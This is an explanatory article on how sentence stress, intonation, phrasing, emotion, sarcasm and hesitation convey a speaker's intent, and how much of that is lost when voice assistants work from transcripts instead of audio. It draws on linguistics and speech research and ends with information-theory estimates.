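# What text-only training loses when intent is carried by tone of voice

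## Speech, transcripts and the two ways to build a voice system

Listeners work out what a speaker wants partly from tone of voice, including which words are stressed, whether the pitch rises or falls, and whether the speaker slows down or sighs. Most AI language models learned from written text, which records little of this. How much a voice assistant loses as a result depends on how often the meaning depends on tone, and on how engineers connected the assistant's microphone to its language model.

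Sentence stress is the extra prominence a speaker gives a word, usually to contrast or highlight something. Stressing a different word can change what the speaker means. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025), a set of recordings for testing whether AI models understand emphasis, illustrates this with the sentence "I didn't say she stole the money".

| Stressed word | What a listener will usually understand |
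|---|---|
| *I* | Somebody else said it |
| *didn't* | A flat denial, probably of an accusation |
| *say* | I may have hinted it, or thought it |
| *she* | Somebody stole the money, but I didn't name her |
| *stole* | She has the money, but perhaps she borrowed it |
| *money* | She stole something else |

(Stress on *the* is also possible, but it is hard to think of an occasion for it.) A typist would transcribe all six versions as the same seven words.

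### Prosody

Prosody is the pitch, timing, loudness and voice quality of speech, as distinct from its words. Software can measure most of it directly from a recording. Pitch corresponds to fundamental frequency, or F0, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. This is around 120 times a second for many men and 200 for many women, but it changes constantly as they talk. Timing corresponds to the duration of each syllable and pause, and loudness to intensity, the energy in the sound. Voice quality is harder to reduce to one number. It is the difference between a breathy voice and a creaky or tense one at the same pitch and loudness, and it depends largely on how the vocal folds meet as they vibrate.

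Someone who stresses *she* in the example will typically say it higher, longer and louder than the words around it. Yosha and colleagues add vowel quality to these cues. A stressed vowel gets its full sound, while an unstressed one tends to move towards the "uh" at the start of *about*. Despite the similar name, vowel quality has little to do with voice quality.

Some uses of prosody are linguistic, meaning they do what grammar or punctuation might otherwise do. "She's leaving" is normally a statement with a falling pitch and a question with a rising one. Contrastive stress, as on *she* above, is also linguistic. Other uses are affective, meaning they convey the speaker's emotion or attitude, such as irritation or reluctance. The two are easy to confuse because they use the same physical features of speech. A jump in pitch can mark a question, surprise, or both. When Yosha and colleagues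 assembled a second test set from existing recordings, they kept only the emotionally neutral ones so that emotion would not confound a test of stress. Yet one of their own types of stress is both linguistic and affective. In "They *loved* how you treated her dog", the emphasis picks out a word and also intensifies the feeling.

Researchers also use a broader term, paralinguistic cues, for anything audible besides words that bears on meaning or on the speaker's state. Examples include an angry tone, a sigh and a tremor in the voice.

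### What a transcript keeps, drops and adds

Speech recognition (ASR) software turns a recording into a transcript, a written record of the words in order. Sometimes it records a little more. The recogniser in *Voxtral 3*, a set of speech tools from the French AI company Mistral, also labels who said what. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attaches start and end times in milliseconds to the transcript fragments that its newest voice interface sends out. A long silence before an answer is therefore recoverable in principle, if the developer passes the times on and the language model uses them. Transcripts usually don't record pitch, loudness or voice quality. They mostly omit sighs, and many recognisers remove the "um" that would have shown a speaker hesitating.

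Recognisers also add punctuation and capital letters, which speakers don't pronounce. The software predicts them mainly from how people usually punctuate similar wording, though it may also use pauses and pitch. A question mark after "She's leaving" is therefore one of the few ways intonation can show up in an ordinary transcript, but it is weak evidence, because a reader can't tell whether it came from the speaker's voice or from the usual punctuation of such words.

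The words in a transcript are also guesses, though usually good ones. Voxtral lets developers supply key terms and background text to make its guesses favour the expected vocabulary. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026), which compares different kinds of voice system, gives an example of a wrong guess. In a quiz question about a "mountie" at a subway, the recogniser transcribed "mountie" as "Amante". Without that clue to Canada, the language model answered New York instead of Toronto. Checking the transcript against the recording exposes an error of that kind, but lost stress doesn't show up as an error, because every word in the transcript of "I didn't say *she* stole the money" is correct.

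Writing can convey tone of voice. Novelists use italics, and people typing messages use capitals, emoji and "ugh". A transcript could include similar cues, but a standard speech recogniser omits them because it is designed to get the words right.

### One utterance through a cascade

A cascade is a voice system that transcribes speech and passes only the transcript to a text language model. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* calls this design a "chained voice pipeline".

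Suppose a manager is dictating to an email assistant. A colleague has misquoted him, and he says, "I didn't say *she* stole the money. Write back and tell him that." He wants the reply to say that money is missing and that he has accused nobody in particular.

The microphone turns his voice into a stream of numbers. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* specifies 16,000 samples a second at two bytes each for voice input to Gemini models, so in that format his two-second first sentence takes up 64,000 bytes. A program called a turn detector detects when he has finished. The recogniser then converts the first sentence into 33 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. Most of what it discards doesn't matter, such as the hum of the room, the microphone's effect on the sound and the fine detail of the waveform, but it also discards the peak in pitch on *she*. A text language model reads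 the characters and drafts the email, and a third program, text-to-speech, reads the draft aloud.

Tone is lost when the recogniser passes its transcript to the language model, and no later stage can recover it. If earlier messages show that the argument is about who took the money, the model may well choose the right reading from context, but it would have chosen the same reading if the manager had stressed *stole*.

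Uberti and Malkani (2026), two OpenAI staff, write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that cascades added delay and ignored cues such as tone and pacing. Amazon made a similar complaint in 2025 when it launched its voice model Nova Sonic. The complaint about tone follows from how cascades are built, so it holds even though both companies were promoting a replacement, which would normally be a reason for caution. StressTest consists largely of minimal pairs, recordings with the same words whose delivery, and therefore meaning, differs. A system that receives only an accurate transcript, and always answers the same input in the same way, must give both recordings in a pair the same answer, so it gets one right and the other wrong. On a balanced set it scores 50%, however capable its language model is.

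How much this matters in practice depends on the task. Transcribing a spoken request for the capital of France loses nothing needed to answer it. Billa calls such tasks text-sufficient and contrasts them with text-insufficient tasks such as detecting sarcasm, where the answer can depend on prosody that the transcript leaves out.

An expressive reply is also poor evidence that a system detected the user's tone. Mistral's text-to-speech model adjusts its emotion, pace and emphasis to the conversation, which a text-to-speech model can do from the words alone. An assistant may sound sympathetic only because of the words "my dog died", and it would then sound just as sympathetic if the user had read them from a play in a bored voice.

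### The same utterance through a speech-native model

A speech-native model is a language model that receives a representation of the audio itself. It is also called a speech LLM, an audio-LLM, a LALM (large audio-language model) or an SLM (speech-aware language model) in papers. Designs vary, but a common one works like this.

The manager's recording first goes to an audio encoder, a neural network that turns sound into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers, each summarising a short slice of the recording. The vectors for the slices that contain *she* can in principle encode that the word was high and long, as well as which word it was. The projector, usually a much smaller network, then converts these vectors into the form in which the language model takes in words. This allows the model's input to combine audio with ordinary text, such as an instruction to be brief. The last component,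 the backbone, is the text-trained language model, which processes the whole input and composes the reply.

The backbone is often a model that people can also use on its own. Billa pairs the speech-native model Ultravox with Meta's text model Llama-3.1-8B because Llama is Ultravox's backbone, and pairs Qwen2-Audio with Qwen2-7B for the same reason. Some systems have no projector in the sense above. They may convert speech into discrete audio tokens, a sort of alphabet of sounds, or let the backbone draw on the encoder's output during processing through cross-attention. A system may reply in text, which an application displays or sends to a separate text-to-speech program, or generate speech directly.

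This design can lose tone at several points, though loss isn't inevitable at any of them. If developers trained the encoder to recognise words, they rewarded it for treating all six versions of the sentence alike, and it may have learned to discard the differences. A projector trained to make speech resemble text can pass on the word and drop the emphasis. Even if the pitch peak on *she* reaches the backbone intact, the backbone may not use it, because nothing in its training text resembled a peak in pitch. Some of this evidently happens, since Billa found that several speech-native models behave on many tasks much like a cascade with the same backbone.

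### Two meanings of "text-only training"

The phrase "text-only training" can refer to two situations. In a cascade, the language model learned from text and receives only text. In a speech-native model, the backbone learned from text before its developers trained the system to accept sound. A person who complains that an assistant "doesn't get tone" could be talking about either.

If a cascade misses the speaker's intent because the meaning depended on a cue that never reached the transcript, the fault is not in the backbone, and the remedy is to send it more than a transcript. A speech-native model may receive the cue but not use it. In that case, more audio of the same kind will not help, and the remedy is probably a change in training.

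Yosha and colleagues set two tasks on the same recordings, which help show whether a model lost a vocal cue or failed to use it. In one task, the model gets the audio with a correct transcript and has to name the stressed word, and in the other it has to choose what the speaker meant. If it names the word correctly but picks the wrong meaning, it has the cue but failed to use it. Failure to name the word is harder to interpret, because the encoder may have discarded the peak in pitch, or the vectors may still contain it in a form the backbone never learned to use.

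### Which design current products use

Both designs were in commercial use in 2026. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs blind comparisons in which people talk live with two voice systems and choose between them. According to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, most entries are "native audio models", which take in and produce audio directly, and the rest are cascades.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Live is speech-native. It takes audio and returns audio, and written transcripts of either are optional. According to Google's guide, a feature called affective dialog lets Gemini adapt its response style to the user's expression and tone. Developers have to switch it on, so two applications that run on Gemini could treat an irritated caller differently because of a single setting. Amazon also sells a speech-to-speech model, *Nova 2 Sonic*, and OpenAI's Realtime API offers a single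 model that interprets the audio, decides what to do and answers in speech.

Cascades are still used, partly because the transcript in the middle is useful. OpenAI still recommends the chained design to developers who want to inspect or change the text between stages, for instance to run policy checks before the language model responds. Its sample code for that design uses GPT-6 Astra, so a cascade can include a recent, capable language model. Voxtral 3 also follows the classic arrangement, with a speech-to-text model, a reasoning step and a text-to-speech model in one pipeline.

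Claude, Anthropic's assistant, also appears to be a cascade, although the company does not say so outright. Anthropic (2026) lists the inputs of its autumn models as text, "including voice dictation", and images. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as the inputs for all its current models. According to Anthropic's *Use voice mode*, people in the app talk to the same models they use in text chat, and on the web and desktop their speech appears in the chat box as a written prompt. Another component may detect tone, but nothing in these descriptions suggests one.

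ChatGPT's voice mode mixes the two designs. It runs on GPT-Live, a speech-native model that can listen and speak at the same time. Uberti and Malkani explain that GPT-Live keeps the conversation going and consults a separate, larger model when a request needs deeper reasoning or tools. In the version for developers, that second model can be a backend text model such as GPT-6 Astra, or one from another company. The model that handles the harder reasoning may therefore not receive the user's voice, even though GPT-Live does.

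What the backend receives depends on the set-up. In one mode, GPT-Live supplies what OpenAI calls "conversation context", a term that doesn't specify whether any description of tone is included. In the other, the developer's application assembles the request from saved transcripts, which OpenAI warns may contain mistakes. OpenAI also advises developers to keep enough history to make sense of short replies such as "yes". That history shows what the caller was agreeing to, but not that they sighed before saying "yes" and sounded about to change their mind, unless GPT-Live remarked on it aloud or the application analysed the audio itself.

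## How tone of voice changes what a speaker means

A speaker can change a message without changing its words, for example by sighing before "yes". Five kinds of cue matter for requests to an assistant: which word the speaker stresses, how the pitch moves, where the breaks fall, what feeling the voice conveys and how sure the speaker sounds. People often combine them. For *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026) listened to 32 utterances from unscripted conversations and counted 107 things the speakers were doing besides conveying the literal content, or 3.3 per utterance. In their example, a friend might ask "did you see her?" in a way that shows breathless interest, urges the other person to go on with his story and allows for his feelings after a break-up. The count was informal, so the average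 is approximate, but a single label such as "question" or "angry" will usually leave something out.

### Sentence stress

Stress can change the meaning of a request, as it does with "I didn't say she stole the money". If a user says "Don't email Ana the draft" with stress on *email*, Ana should probably get the draft some other way. With stress on *Ana*, somebody else should get it. With stress on *draft*, Ana should get something else, presumably the final version. An assistant that sends nothing to anybody would follow the literal words in all three cases, but might not do what the user wanted in any of them.

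The linguist Mats Rooth gave what is now the standard account of how this works, in a 1985 dissertation and a 1992 paper, *A Theory of Focus Interpretation*. Linguists call the part of a sentence that stress highlights its focus. In Rooth's theory a sentence with a focus has two meanings. One is its ordinary meaning. The other is a set of alternatives, which the listener gets by replacing the focus with other things of the same type. For "She stole the money", the sets look like this:

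- stress on *she*: { *x* stole the money, where *x* is any relevant person }
- stress on *money*: { she stole *y*, where *y* is any relevant thing }

Both sets contain the ordinary meaning, but the other members of the first set are claims about other thieves, while those of the second are claims about other stolen things. The listener then has to work out why the speaker brought up these alternatives. The speaker may be answering "Who stole the money?", whose possible answers are exactly the first set, or correcting somebody who blamed the wrong person. Stress supplies the alternatives, and the rest of the sentence and the conversation determine whether the speaker is rejecting them, contrasting them or choosing among them.

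Stress can affect whether a sentence is true. "I only sent *Ana* the draft" is false if Ben got it too. "I only sent Ana the *draft*" can still be true in that case, but it is false if Ana also got the invoice. In *Prosodic Effects of Discourse Salience and Association with Focus*, Wagner, Breen and colleagues treat this link between stress and words like "only" as one of three separate influences on prosody. The other two are whether a phrase evokes alternatives and whether it refers to something already prominent in the conversation.

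Stress doesn't always signal a contrast, though, because most English sentences have a main stress somewhere. Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle proposed in 1968 that syntax assigns normal stress by rule. Dwight Bolinger disagreed in his 1972 paper *Accent Is Predictable (If You're a Mind-Reader)*. He argued that speakers stress what they want to highlight, which no rule of grammar can predict. Yosha and colleagues side with Bolinger in their test of stress.

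Both views can help a listener. *The Meaning of Intonational Contours in the Interpretation of Discourse* (Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg, 1990) gives the example "Legumes are a good source of vitamins". The main stress would usually fall on *vitamins*, but it moves to *good* if somebody has just called legumes a poor source of vitamins. So stress in an unusual place is strong evidence that the speaker has an alternative in mind, while stress on the last important word is weak evidence, because the speaker might have put it there anyway. In the email example, an assistant should be least confident about the version "Don't email Ana the *draft*".

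*Acoustic Correlates of Information Structure* (Breen, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies in which speakers produced short sentences in reply to different questions. The same words might answer a question about who did something or about what they did it to. Speakers stressed the focused word, the one that answered the question, by making it longer, louder and higher in pitch. They stressed an object more when it alone was the answer than when the whole sentence was. They did not reliably mark whether the focused word contrasted with an alternative somebody had mentioned or was new information. They marked that difference only when the researchers made them aware of the ambiguity, and then they made the contrasted words longer and louder but *lower* in pitch. For listeners, tone of voice is therefore a more dependable guide to which word is in focus than to why the speaker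 focused on it.

People are good at inferring what a speaker means from stress when the stress is clear. Yosha and colleagues played 100 recordings from StressTest to human listeners, three per recording, and asked them to choose between two possible meanings. Individual listeners chose correctly 92.6% of the time, and the majority vote was right for 96.0% of recordings. On their second set, which has four speakers, individual accuracy was 89.6%. The conditions were favourable because a professional actor recorded StressTest with a particular meaning in mind, and the listeners were given two meanings to choose from, unlike someone who hears "Don't email *Ana* the draft" in conversation.

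### Pitch contours

Suppose an assistant asks, "Do you want me to cancel the booking?" and the user replies, "Cancel it?" with rising pitch. This is an echo question, which repeats the assistant's words to query them. The user wants an explanation or is astonished at the idea. With falling pitch, the same two words are an instruction to cancel, so an assistant that confuses the two could cancel a holiday the user still wanted.

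A pitch contour, or tune, is the pattern of rises and falls in pitch over a phrase. It is largely independent of stress. Ladd (1980), in *The Structure of Intonational Meaning*, treats the two separately, calling stress "accent" and the tune "intonation". Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg use the legumes sentence to show that a speaker can choose a question-like or a statement-like tune whichever word is stressed.

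They describe tunes with two levels, high (H) and low (L), in three kinds of position. A pitch accent, written with an asterisk, falls on a stressed word. A phrase accent controls the pitch from the last stressed word to the end of the phrase. A boundary tone, written with a percent sign, comes at the end of the phrase. For "It's on Thursday", with the stress on *Thursday*, their analysis gives roughly the following.

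| Tune | How it sounds | What it usually conveys |
|---|---|---|
| H* L L% | High on *Thursday*, then down to the bottom of the voice | I'm telling you it's on Thursday |
| H* L H% | High, then a fall, then a small rise | It's on Thursday, and there is more to come |
| H* H H% | High, then higher still | I believe it's on Thursday; is that right? |
| L* H H% | Low on *Thursday*, then a climb | Is it on Thursday? (Or: Thursday? Surely not) |
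| L*+H L H% | Low, a late rise, a fall and another rise | Uncertainty, disbelief, politeness or irony, depending on context |

Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg argue that each part of the tune adds its own meaning, and that these meanings concern what speaker and hearer take to be common ground. A high pitch accent marks something as new information for the hearer to add to their shared beliefs. A low one makes the item prominent without asserting anything about it. A low accent therefore suits both an ordinary yes-no question, where the speaker wants the hearer to do the asserting, and an expression of disbelief. They illustrate disbelief with an old émigré joke in which the authorities force a Bolshevik to confess in public. He reads out "I was wrong", "And Stalin was right" and "I should apologize" exactly as written, but with the tune of a question on each.

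Hearers use the pitch at the end of a phrase to judge whether to connect it with what comes next. If someone says "The train leaves at seven" with a final rise and continues "There's a full moon tonight", the hearer is likely to look for a link between the moon and the timetable. If the first sentence ends low instead, the hearer is more likely to treat the two as separate remarks.

Earlier analysts, including Bolinger and Ladd, had mostly given meanings to whole contours. Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg object that this misses what contours have in common, such as the high ending shared by both kinds of question in the table. But their own approach makes the meanings very abstract, so getting from "prominent but not asserted" to "astonished" takes a good deal of inference about the situation. Their evidence is also mainly constructed examples and remarks they happened to overhear, which they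 judged by ear. They called the theory a first approximation, which seems right.

Pitch does not reliably rise in questions or fall in statements. English questions with *who*, *what* or *where* commonly use the same falling tune (H* L L%) as plain statements. Niebuhr (2017), a survey of research on German, calls question intonation a "myth" and quotes an earlier finding of "no obligatory connection" between a question's grammatical form and the direction of its final pitch movement. Statements can also rise. Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg report a case in which a visitor told a receptionist "My name is Mark Liberman" with a rise, to ask whether she was expecting him. A rise is most useful to an assistant when the words alone don't make the speaker's intent clear, as in "Cancel it".

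### Phrase breaks

"Email the client with the invoice" could mean that the assistant should attach the invoice or write to the client who has it. Speakers can show which they mean by where they divide the sentence. A break after *client* links *with the invoice* to *email*, while a break after *email* keeps *the client with the invoice* together. Speakers often mark a break by stretching the word before it, and may also change pitch there, without necessarily falling silent.

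*Using prosody to avoid ambiguity* (Snedeker and Trueswell, 2003) tested whether ordinary people use tone of voice to make an ambiguous sentence clear, and whether listeners understand them. In each of 32 pairs, a speaker and a listener sat on opposite sides of a screen with identical sets of toys, including a large loose flower, a frog holding a small flower and an empty-handed frog. An experimenter showed the speaker an action, either tapping the empty-handed frog with the large flower or tapping the flower-holding frog by hand. The speaker memorised the sentence "Tap the frog with the flower" and said it to the listener, who had to perform the action without asking questions.

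Listeners used a tool 66% of the time when the speaker had seen the flower used as a tool, and 24% of the time when the speaker had seen the other action. Overall, they chose the right meaning on about 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Sixty-nine percent of listeners were right on the first ambiguous sentence they heard, so they had not learned to do this through practice.

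In the recordings, when speakers meant the flower as a tool, *frog* and the pause after it lasted 742 milliseconds on average, against 329 when they meant it as part of the description. The verb *tap* and its pause were shorter in the first case, at 411 milliseconds, than in the second, at 540. A trained analyst who labelled the breaks found that 68% of the sentences had helpful phrasing, 22% were neutral and 10% had phrasing that suited the wrong meaning. Listeners would have done better by following those labels strictly, so some of the missing 30% was due to them rather than the speakers. In a later eye-tracking experiment, the speaker's prosody influenced listeners even before they reached the ambiguous phrase.

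Snedeker and Trueswell then gave the speaker toys that fitted only the intended meaning, while the listener kept the ambiguous toys. The useful breaks almost vanished. *Frog* and its pause now lasted 383 milliseconds for one meaning and 350 for the other. Listeners used a tool 41% of the time when they should have and 34% when they shouldn't, a difference too small to show that prosody helped. Failure to notice the ambiguity may not explain this result, because among speakers who meant the flower as a description, those who had noticed the ambiguity did no better than those who hadn't. Snedeker and Trueswell conclude that speakers provide the cues when the situation doesn't already make the meaning clear to them.

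A voice assistant is often in a situation much like this second experiment. The user is thinking of one invoice and one client and sees no ambiguity, but the assistant, searching a mailbox, may find two readings that both make sense. If Snedeker and Trueswell are right, the user's voice is least likely to help in these cases.

Kraljic and Brennan (2005), in *Prosodic disambiguation of syntactic structure*, got a more encouraging result. Their speakers followed pictures and made up the instructions themselves, producing sentences such as "Put the dog in the basket on the star". They gave helpful cues whether or not the situation was ambiguous, and most seemed not to know which it was when they began to speak. This suggests that the cues came from how they habitually plan speech, not from trying to help the listener. The study has the advantage that spontaneous instructions are closer than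 memorised ones to what people say to assistants. But the two studies also used different sentences, and some kinds of grouping may be easier to mark than others. Snedeker and Casserly (2010) later gave a summary of the field that fits both studies. They said that untrained speakers do vary their prosody with sentence structure, and untrained listeners can use it, but the cues disappear under some circumstances.

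### Feeling and intention

Anger tends to make a voice louder, faster and higher. A customer who asks "Where's my parcel?" in that voice wants the same tracking information as a calm one, but may also want an apology or to talk to a person. Tone can also change the point of a remark altogether. *Neural bases of social communicative intentions in speech* (Hellbernd and Sammler, 2018) gives the example of "Excuse me", which can be an apology or a criticism depending on the tone.

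In an earlier experiment, the same two researchers tested whether this is a matter of emotion or whether the voice can convey an intention directly. In *Prosody conveys speaker's intentions*, Hellbernd and Sammler (2016) asked four German voice coaches to say two real words, *Bier* (beer) and *Bar* (bar), and two invented ones, *Diem* and *Dahm*, as criticism, doubt, naming, suggestion, warning and wish. The speakers read a short scenario for each intention first to get into the part. Each speaker recorded each word eight times in each of the six ways, which made 768 recordings in total.

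Ten people heard the real words and ten others heard the invented ones, all without context, and picked which of the six intentions they heard. They were right 82% of the time for real words and 73% for invented ones, against 17% for guessing. A statistical classifier using seven acoustic measurements, such as duration, loudness and the rise in pitch, was right 92% and 93% of the time. Warnings were the loudest, with a pitch that rose and then fell. Naming was low, flat and quiet. Listeners had the most trouble with criticism, which they tended to mistake for doubt, and the two were acoustically very similar.

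To separate intention from emotion, the researchers had listeners rate how positive and how excited each recording sounded, then statistically removed whatever those ratings could explain. The acoustic measurements still predicted how strongly listeners heard each intention. The predictions got noticeably worse only for warning and naming, the most and least excited of the six intentions. So a warning is conveyed partly by sounding excited, but doubt can't be reduced to a mood in the same way. An assistant that classified voices only as happy, sad or angry would miss some of what its users were trying to do. It might detect agitation in "The oven!" without recognising a warning to turn the oven off.

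The accuracy figures are probably higher than they would be for everyday speech. The speakers had only one syllable to convey an intention, which would lead most people to exaggerate, and listeners knew that the answer was one of six. The conventions also depend partly on the language. *Recognizing social communicative intentions in the voice*, a 2025 study, used two-syllable words spoken with six intentions by German and Mandarin speakers. German and Chinese listeners relied on some of the same cues, but each group also applied habits from its own language that didn't fully work for the other language.

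### Sarcasm

"Great, put another meeting in my Friday" can be an instruction or a complaint. If it is sarcastic, the speaker's attitude is roughly the opposite of what the words express, and an assistant should not book the meeting. The acoustic evidence is mixed, although many people would say they can simply hear the difference in a drawl or a flat voice.

The most consistent finding is that sarcastic speech takes longer, because speakers slow down, stretch words or pause. Findings on pitch conflict. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of English, some of which found lower average pitch in sarcasm and others higher. Studies of Cantonese also conflict, with a 2009 study reporting raised pitch and a 2025 study with more natural recordings reporting lowered pitch. Differences in method don't seem to explain the conflicting results.

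Chen and colleagues also measured two collections themselves, 1,202 clips from English-language sitcoms and 2,705 from Chinese stand-up comedy. They express each difference between sarcastic and sincere clips as an effect size, Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Feature of sarcastic clips | English sitcoms | Mandarin stand-up |
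|---|---|---|
| Duration | Longer (0.32) | Longer (0.76) |
| Total length of pauses | Not a leading cue | Longer (0.80) |
| Pitch | Lower median (−0.40) | More peaks (0.74); average level not a leading cue |
| Loudness | Higher maximum (0.47) | More peaks (0.73) |

Even with the largest of these differences, sarcastic and sincere speech overlap a lot. The clips also come from comic performers, who need the whole audience to get the joke. And because the sarcastic and sincere clips contain different words, some of the extra duration may come from longer sentences.

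In their 2005 paper *Is There an Ironic Tone of Voice?*, Gregory Bryant and Jean Fox Tree compared spontaneous irony from talk radio with other speech from the same programmes. They found only one acoustic difference, in how much the loudness varied, and only in the most clear-cut examples. They concluded that the idea of a single ironic tone was misguided. Speakers have several ways of being ironic, and they use the voice together with the words and the occasion.

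Later work has mostly supported the view that sarcasm has no single tone of voice, but listeners can still use the voice to detect it. According to Chen and colleagues, recent experiments found that listeners can recognise sarcasm from prosody alone, sometimes from the opening of an utterance, before they have heard any word that gives it away. It is difficult to say which cue they use.

Li, Nayak and Coler (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, tested the effects of vocal cues by changing one at a time. They took 24 of Bryant and Fox Tree's sentences, which can be sincere or sarcastic, and used a speech synthesiser to produce each in eight versions, combining fast or slow speech, loud or soft volume, and lively or flat pitch. Sixty-six listeners rated how sarcastic the versions sounded on a five-point scale. Loud versions scored about 0.29 points higher than soft ones.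 Slow speech added 0.06 points and flat pitch 0.14, but the researchers could not distinguish either effect from chance.

The result for slow speech is surprising because duration is the most consistent cue in recordings of real people. A weak manipulation can't explain it, since the versions differed much more in duration than in loudness, relative to the spread of each measure. Slowness may accompany sarcasm without being enough to suggest it, especially when listeners have no conversation to compare it with. Many listeners were also not native English speakers, which the researchers warn may have affected how they weighed the cues.

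The same experiment shows how much individuals differ. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between single listeners was 0.15. The average over all of them was very stable, at 0.92, but a sarcastic remark usually has an audience of one or two. It would be unreasonable to expect an assistant to get every such remark right from the voice when people don't agree with one another. (AI models make a further set of mistakes with sarcasm, because they respond to somewhat different cues from human listeners.)

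Other researchers have looked for irony in the contrast between how a remark sounds and how the same speaker sounded just before it. On this view, a slow, flat "lovely" suggests irony if the speaker had been chattering quickly, but not if they always talk slowly and flatly. If that is right, a short clip on its own may lack the evidence a listener needs, however good the recording is.

### Hesitation and confidence

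An assistant asks, "Shall I send £2,000 to your landlord?" A brisk "yes" is clear approval. A long pause followed by a drawn-out, rising "yes" suggests that the user has doubts about the amount, the landlord or the timing, so the assistant should check before paying.

The acoustic signs of hesitation include pauses, "um", stretched syllables and a final rise. Hellbernd and Sammler's listeners associated doubt with long, high-pitched words that rose, and their speakers produced that pattern on purpose. Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg describe a subtler cue, final lowering. In an ordinary English statement, the pitch range shrinks and sinks over the last half-second or so, and the more it does so, the more finished the statement sounds. They synthesised "Nice talking to you" with and without final lowering. It sounded normal with the lowering, but without it the speaker seemed to have reservations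 they were too polite to voice. A user who says "That's fine" without final lowering has agreed, but may soon change their mind.

Unlike the other mechanisms, hesitation is often unintended. Hellbernd and Sammler distinguish communicative intentions, which a speaker means the hearer to recognise, from emotions and attitudes that simply show. Some hesitation is deliberate, as when someone draws out "well…" to soften a refusal. Much of it is not, and it can have causes unrelated to doubt. The user may be looking for a word, reading a number off a screen or watching a child climb onto a table. A pause before "yes" is therefore a good reason to confirm a request involving £2,000, but not one involving the kitchen light.

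### Why listeners still need context

Researchers disagree about how much meaning prosody carries on its own. One group, which includes Bryant and Fox Tree, holds that unusual prosody mainly signals that the speaker means something beyond the words, and the listener works out what from the context. Hellbernd and Sammler object that a listener can't notice a departure from the default without knowing what the default is. Their own results are also hard to reconcile with the strongest form of this view, since people identified a warning spoken on the meaningless word *Dahm* without any context.

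But they argue that a pattern of prosody only points to a broad area of meaning, which context narrows down. Doubt and criticism can sound alike, and knowing whether the speaker has just tasted the soup would usually tell a listener which one is meant.

Context can determine whether a speaker who uses the last tune in the contour table believes the sentence. Pierrehumbert and Hirschberg imagine a waiter asking who ordered the veal and a diner answering "I'm having beef" with this tune. The diner believes the sentence and offers it as a possibly useful answer. They also imagine a waiter bringing roast beef to a vegetarian, who says "I'm having beef" with the same tune but doesn't believe it at all.

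Listeners also use the words themselves very quickly to work out what a speaker means. Snedeker and Yuan (2008) tracked the eye movements of adults and of children aged four to six as they heard sentences like "You can feel the frog with the feather". In both groups, the wording affected where people looked within about 200 milliseconds of the start of the critical word. Prosody can reinforce or conflict with what the words and the scene already make likely. This is one reason the amount of information a voice adds, which researchers can measure in bits, differs so much between kinds of meaning.

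Context also includes the speaker's habits. Hellbernd and Sammler point out that listeners adjust to a person's style and, once they know it, may even reverse how they interpret a cue. For example, some people routinely end statements with a rising pitch. A stranger may mistake their "I sent it yesterday" for a question, but will usually stop making that mistake after a few sentences.

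## How much meaning a transcript leaves out

A transcript doesn't record how "great" sounded, but someone who reads "great, another meeting" may guess the tone from the words. The transcript loses only the meaning that the voice alone conveys. Researchers have measured this loss by training computer models, and asking people, to work out what a speaker meant from a transcript or a recording.

### Measuring meaning in bits

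Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures uncertainty as entropy. One bit of entropy is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If half the remarks in a collection are sarcastic, someone who knows nothing else about a remark has one bit of uncertainty about whether it is sarcastic. If only one remark in twenty is sarcastic, the uncertainty falls to 0.29 bits, because "sincere" is nearly always the right guess. The formula is

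H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where Y is the feature of interest, here sarcasm, and the sum runs over its possible values, here "sarcastic" and "sincere".

Mutual information is how much a piece of evidence reduces that uncertainty:

MI(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

X is the evidence, such as a transcript or a recording, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone has examined it. If transcripts always settled whether a remark was sarcastic, H(Y | X) would be zero, and the mutual information in the half-and-half collection would be one bit. If transcripts didn't help, the mutual information would be zero.

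H(Y) is easy to estimate by counting. H(Y | X) is harder because nobody knows the true probability that a particular recording is sarcastic. The usual solution is to train a classifier, a model that assigns a probability to each possible answer, and test it on examples it hasn't seen. Its penalty on each example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The penalty is 1 bit if that probability was 50%, 0.32 bits if it was 80%, and 2.32 bits if the classifier was confidently wrong and gave the correct answer only 20%. The average penalty is called the cross-entropy.

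Even a perfect classifier can't remove the uncertainty that the evidence leaves, so a classifier's cross-entropy is at least as large as H(Y | X), apart from chance variation in the test sample. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(Y) therefore tends to underestimate the mutual information, and a better classifier gives a closer estimate.

### Sarcasm, emotion and questions

In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare transcripts with recordings. For the transcripts, they trained versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text model. For the recordings, they used the audio encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and wav2vec 2.0, another speech model. Each model received one sentence at a time.

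The sarcasm data were 690 clips from television sitcoms, half of them sarcastic. The emotion data came from podcasts and covered ten categories of emotion. For the third test, the researchers took about 19,000 sentences from the same podcasts, roughly half of them questions. They removed full stops, commas and question marks so that the text models couldn't use the punctuation to identify questions.

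A recording contains the words as well as the voice. To find what the voice adds, Yadavalli and colleagues subtract the information in the text from the information in the audio:

MI(Y; A | T) = MI(Y; A) − MI(Y; T)

The result was 0.20 bits for sarcasm, 0.46 for emotion and 0.38 for questions. The other figures in this table are approximate and derived from the reported ratios.

| Feature | Initial uncertainty | Removed by the transcript | Removed by the audio | Unique to the audio |
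|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1 bit | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | about 2.5 bits | 0.05 or less | about 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Questions | 1 bit | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

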